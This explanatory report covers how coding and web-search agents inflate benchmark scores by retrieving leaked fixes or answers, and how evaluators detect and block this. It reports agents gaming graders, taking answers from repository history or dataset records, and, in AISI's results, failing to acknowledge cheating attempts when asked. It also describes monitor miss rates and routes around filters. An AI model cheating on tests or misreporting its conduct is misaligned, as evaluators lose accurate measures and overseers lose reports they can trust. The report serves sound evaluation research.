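In 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer, tested how much benchmark scores depend on open sources. Jain describes two barriers in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The first, history isolation, leaves the agent a single commit, the buggy version, and restores the original history only for scoring. The second is a proxy, a program that every network request has to pass through. It allows only requests to listed package registries, the sites from which projects download the packages they depend on.

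A list of allowed sites is safer than a list of blocked ones. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, also isolates the history when it runs SWE-Bench Pro, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a network block that covers only five GitHub addresses. An agent can still reach a copy of the fix anywhere else on the web, and CAIS accepts that its measures may not be comprehensive. Cursor's list leaves a smaller gap. A package registry may still offer a later release of the library under repair, which could contain the fix, so the operator also has to pin the package versions.

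Cursor also used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro in its ordinary harness. The auditor received each task and transcript, but not whether the run had passed. It classified 57% of runs as reproducing a fix from the public web and 9% as taking one from the repository's history. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix.

The first four rows of the table give Cursor's scores with and without the barriers. The other rows come from *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, in which researchers at Amazon removed only the later history.

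| Benchmark and model | Sources removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | History and web | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | History and web | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | History and web | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | History and web | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Later history | 57.5% | 50.6% |
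| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 | Later history | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Qwen3-Coder Next | Later history | 57.8% | 43.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Later history | 54.0% | 54.5% |

Cursor's audit counts every pass that used a retrieved fix, whereas its score drops reflect the tasks the agent could not solve without one. If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes used a retrieved fix, it passed about 55 of every 100 tasks that way. Had it been unable to solve any of those itself, its score with the barriers in place would have dropped to about 32%. It scored 73%, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix.

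Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate material, because the barriers also removed online documentation and older commits. Cursor did not separate that loss from the loss of the fixes. Jain reports no error rate for the auditor. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it sells Composer 2.5 and prefers its own private benchmark. It did disclose, however, that Composer lost more points on SWE-Bench Pro than any other model in the study.

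The Amazon experiment isolates the leak better. The researchers kept internet access off throughout and left the working files and earlier commits unchanged. Of thirteen models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, ten had scores that changed by about one point or less. The other three, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost between 3.3 and 6.9 points. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4 points.

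The two studies disagree about Claude Opus 4.6, which lost less than one point in Cursor's harness, and the prompts may explain why. The Amazon researchers gave Claude models a target, such as fifty or more tool calls, which probably leads an agent to look at more of the history. Jain reports that attempts to find fixes increased when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. The size of the leak depends on the harness and prompt as well as the model, so an operator can't apply a correction from another study.

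Isolation can fail because of an overlooked detail, such as the version of a program installed on the agent's machine. One of Cursor's tasks concerned a bug in jq, a program for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with its installed copy of jq, but that copy already included the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had fixed the bug, which made it more likely to search for the fix.

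Some possible leaks are also in the history the operator meant to keep. The evaluation in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) removed each official fix and everything after it, then checked 386 transcripts. In five of them, the agent had opened an older commit that changed a file the official fix also changes. Removing those commits would have changed the task. Reading them may not count as a leak, since *FrogNano* tells its reviewers to treat reading an older commit as ordinary debugging, even if the old code resembles the official patch.

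### When the task needs the web

An operator cannot block the web when the task is to search it. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, took medical questions from Cochrane reviews, which gather the studies on a question and summarise their findings. The agent had to find the evidence and reach its own conclusion, but the published review would have given it the answer. Jung and colleagues therefore put a filter between the web tools and the model, and they call the result a clean room. The filter has the same function as the monitor, but it follows fixed rules.

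The filter removes search results from Cochrane's sites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, and anything published after the review. It also withholds web pages whose text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title. Jung and colleagues checked 150 tool outputs by hand, half of which the filter had acted on. On average, 93% of what the filter removed should have been removed, and it caught 97% of what it should have. No copy of a review got through, but some indirect leaks did, such as news coverage of a review.

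They compared the facts in each answer with the review and gave the answer a single score from 0 to 1 that combined accuracy and completeness. The test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. The filter lowered every system's score by 0.020 to 0.172. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337.

Jung and colleagues attribute much of the unfiltered performance to finding the review. Over-filtering may also have contributed to the drop, because the filter withholds the many medical papers that mention Cochrane. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 with no web access and 0.300 with filtered access, so the filtered web gave it no net benefit. The rules also need updating, and Jung and colleagues had to extend the filter after one model reached a review by a route the rules did not cover.

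An evaluator can filter only what passes through tools it controls. Some of the agents ran on their providers' servers and did not connect directly to the harness, so Jung and colleagues needed other arrangements, such as offering the filtered tools over the internet. They excluded agents that offered no suitable connection. They tested Google's AI Overview and the medical service OpenEvidence without the filter, as the public uses them. OpenEvidence scored 0.522, but nobody can tell how much of that came from finding the review. If a provider allows an evaluator only to block listed websites, the block would stop Cochrane's own pages but not a newspaper article that reports the review's conclusion.

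*Glasseek* applies a similar filter to BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that agents answer by searching the web. The filter blocks sites that host benchmark data and drops search results that name a benchmark. Five open models tried to reach such material in 2.1% to 11.2% of their runs, and blocking it lowered their overall scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points. On the questions from its leaked runs, the most affected model, Agents-A1, scored 91.6% without the filter and 46.5% with it. The filter does not stop models from recalling answers from memory, which matters because GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp without searching. *Glasseek* also promotes its own model but gives no leakage rate for it.

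### Reviewing transcripts

Removing sources blocks only the routes an operator has thought of, so someone still has to check what the agents did. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several models review each transcript, using a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, the run's score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10 and gives the numbers of the messages it relied on. In its published figures, CAISI counted a detection if the average confidence was at least 5.

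Cursor hid the score from the auditor, which may prevent the auditor from treating every pass as suspicious. CAISI instead told its reviewers whether an agent had succeeded, because it found that they struggled to judge this themselves.

Hamin and Edelman report that models succeeded through solution contamination in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. They succeeded by gaming the grader in at least another 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified logs and 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. These rates can't be compared directly with Cursor's 63%, because CAISI counted all its logs, while Cursor's figure is a share of successful runs by a newer model on another benchmark. CAISI's figures are lower bounds, since reviewers miss cases.

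In July 2026, AISI published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on its hacking exercises. Its monitor, also a language model, detected attempted cheating by all five, in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures are also lower bounds, and they include failed attempts.

When AISI also asked the models about what they had done, the models did not reliably acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 also rarely wrote any reasoning about these actions. An operator who relies on an agent's own account will therefore miss many breaches.

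People reviewed the transcripts behind all of AISI's published capability results, and AISI knows of no cheating that has inflated them, though everyone could have missed a case. Checking transcripts also slows the work down. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another testing organisation.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* measured how often model reviewers agree with human graders. When checking runs for access to the answer, GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases the graders confirmed and correctly cleared 84% of the other runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% but correctly cleared 95%.

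Suppose 50 runs in 1,000 involved access to the answer. GPT-5.4 would catch 35 of them and wrongly flag 152 others, so fewer than one in five of its flags would be correct. Sonnet would wrongly flag only about 48 runs but would miss 29 of the 50. These models are useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but an operator should not fail a run on a model's flag alone.

Finding no violations is informative only if the reviewers have read enough transcripts. The same researchers calculate that if a human reviewer catches 80% of violations, about 75 transcripts without a violation are needed to conclude that the true rate is below 5%. If the reviewer is a model that catches half, about 120 are needed.

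### Why a matching answer does not prove use

Two BrowseComp runs in *Glasseek* show that a match between an agent's answer and a leaked one can be misleading. In one run, the agent had to find the years in which a certain author had worked as a probation officer. It recognised the benchmark question, searched for its exact wording, and found a dataset record with the answer. Its final answer matched the record, but it had already found the same years in independent sources. Although the agent had plainly looked for the benchmark's answer, the leak may not have changed the result.

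In the other run, the agent opened a public discussion of a mistake in the benchmark's answer and repeated the corrected answer in its reasoning. The grader still marked its final response wrong, so a reviewer who checked only successful runs would have missed this breach.

Some transcripts leave little doubt that an agent broke the rules. Another agent opened a dataset record because it might contain the answer, then wrote that the record gave the answer directly. In a CVE-Bench run, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it apparently remembered from training, and the human grader and both model reviewers were unsure whether this was a violation or a fair use of public knowledge.

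A reviewer who can choose only between "used" and "not used" has to guess when the evidence is inconclusive. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* therefore includes a grade for such evidence. *FrogNano* lets reviewers mark a finding as unclear, and an unclear finding is not enough by itself to classify a run as a confirmed hack. To confirm a leak from later history, reviewers need evidence that the material was newer than the base state, concerned the same issue and influenced the submission.

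*UserSWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents talk with simulated users. Its auditors can flag an attempt even if the harness blocked it, but they distrust a score only if the flagged conduct changed whether the run passed. They spend about one working day on each batch of runs, reading transcripts and adding rules for newly observed failures.

An evaluator can report the final score as a range when some cases are uncertain. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, and the reviewers find that 45 passes were clean, 10 used a leaked fix and 15 are uncertain. If the evaluator counts the ten as failures, the score is between 45% and 60%. To give a single figure, the evaluator would have to decide how to count the 15 uncertain passes without enough evidence, and readers wouldn't see that decision in the score.

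Seeing the answer is normally enough to disqualify a test run, so evaluators can rerun the test without waiting to find out whether the agent used the answer. Whether it used the answer matters more when someone wants to accuse it of copying, or when nobody knows whether it saw the answer at all.

### Labels that travel with the data

Reviewers would have less to reconstruct if the harness recorded where information went while the agent was working. In information-flow control, a method from computer security, the system attaches a label to each piece of data. Any output inherits the labels of all the data used to make it. Before an action such as sending an email, the system checks whether the labels permit it.

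According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), developers now apply this method to agents, mainly to keep untrusted text from steering important actions. An operator could use it to enforce access rules by labelling every source as permitted or barred. In the Django task, a perfect tracker would label each result by what the agent had actually used. A real harness cannot be used to detect which parts of the agent's history the model relied on, so the cautious choice is to assume it relied on everything.

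| What the agent does | Label from a perfect tracker | Label from a cautious harness |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the issue | Permitted | Permitted |
| Notes where the username check is | Permitted | Permitted |
| Opens a later commit that contains the fix | Barred | Barred |
| Changes the pattern to `\Z` | Barred | Barred |
| Corrects a spelling mistake it noticed earlier | Permitted | Barred |
| Describes the layout of the project's folders | Permitted | Barred |

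*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced a system called Fides, describes the cautious version. Each new message adds its label to the conversation's label, and every later tool call and reply carries the combined label. This is safe but, according to the paper, may be overly conservative.

*SPA* (2026) also tracks influence that leaves no copied text, and so applies the *Kastigar* rule against derivative use in software. It requires a plan of the agent's steps and checks the labels along that plan. A model without tools handles the risky text, and its output inherits the labels of its inputs and of the decisions that led to that step. If the agent used the barred Django commit only to learn which file to look at, and copied nothing, its work on that file would still be barred.

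The drawback is that labels spread until every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. An agent that reads one page of uncertain origin at the start of a long job could then do nothing that requires permitted data. The paper mentions asking a person to approve exceptions and using labels that estimate how much information from each source an output carries.

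Label explosion does less harm in a coding test, because the operator wants to know when the agent was first exposed and the cautious harness records that. Everything after that step is suspect, which is also the rule for rolling an agent back. The labels therefore add little to a transcript that shows when the agent opened the commit. They are more useful in ordinary office work, where the consultant with two rival clients cannot throw away a whole day's work because the agent opened one wrong file.

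To keep such work, the harness has to identify what influenced an output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes an approach that picks out the messages that mattered and regenerates the reply from those alone. The new reply cannot depend on any barred message that was left out.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to trace influence through the model. Its benchmark has 140 scenarios in which material from a source did not spread to the output. Fides raised a false alarm in 94 of them and NeuroTaint in one. But the benchmark also has 14 control scenarios with several sources or overlapping topics, and there NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 and Fides in nine. The Django task is of this kind, since the bug report, Python's documentation and the official fix all concern the same pattern. Fourteen scenarios is a small sample, but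 tracing seems least reliable where a patch has several plausible origins.

Labels can also disappear when a harness shortens a long conversation. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) found that some popular coding harnesses lose the record of who said what because they turn messages into plain text before summarising them, while harnesses that keep each message's role in a separate field preserve that record. If the summary of the Django run includes the cause of the bug but not where the agent learned it, a later reviewer may mistake the leaked diagnosis for the agent's own work.

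The harness should therefore give a summary the combined labels of everything it replaces. This spreads the labels further, since one barred message marks the whole summary as barred. Reviewers can check the summary against the full transcript if the harness has kept it. Labels cannot cover what the model learned in training.

### Void the run, rerun it or report both scores

Once an operator knows that some runs are tainted, the easiest remedy is to void them. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if violations are rare, and having the scoring system mark those runs as failures if violations are common. Failing a run is reasonable when the agent broke a rule it had been given. But both methods can produce an inaccurate score, and Cursor's figures suggest that failing every exposed run would fail the agent on many tasks it could have solved anyway.

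Rerunning each exposed task once under clean conditions corrects the score only for the runs that reviewers caught. If 100 passes depended on a leak and the reviewers find 70, the other 30 remain in the score. Rerunning the whole benchmark behind barriers, as Cursor and the Amazon researchers did, does not depend on reviewers finding every affected run. It roughly doubles the computing required if the first set has already been run. Starting with the sealed workspace takes no more computing than an ordinary test, and reviewers can then use the transcripts to check the seal.

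Extra attempts in the clean runs could hide the whole effect of a leak. *Glasseek*'s own 9-billion-parameter model scored 54.5% on BrowseComp with one attempt per question, and 61.6% when it could start again after running out of turns, up to five attempts in all. That 7.1-point gain is larger than the effect of blocking leaks on any of the five models in the same paper.

Reporting both scores makes sense when people will use the agent in both conditions. The open score is probably the better guide for maintaining old copies of public software, and the sealed score for private code. Jain accepts that some tests should leave the web and history open because finding existing material is part of the skill being tested. In those tests, the evaluator has to state which sources were open.

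*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* recommends either using the sealed score or reporting how often agents were exposed to the fix. The exposure count is a poor substitute for the sealed score because it misses fixes that an agent found in other commits and includes tasks that the agent would have solved anyway. It can therefore understate or overstate how much the later history raised the score. GPT-5.4 displayed the exact repair and passed in 5.33% of all tasks, but removing the later history lowered its score by only 3.32 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 4.67% and 6.87 points. The exposure count is still worth publishing when nobody can repeat the runs, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model.
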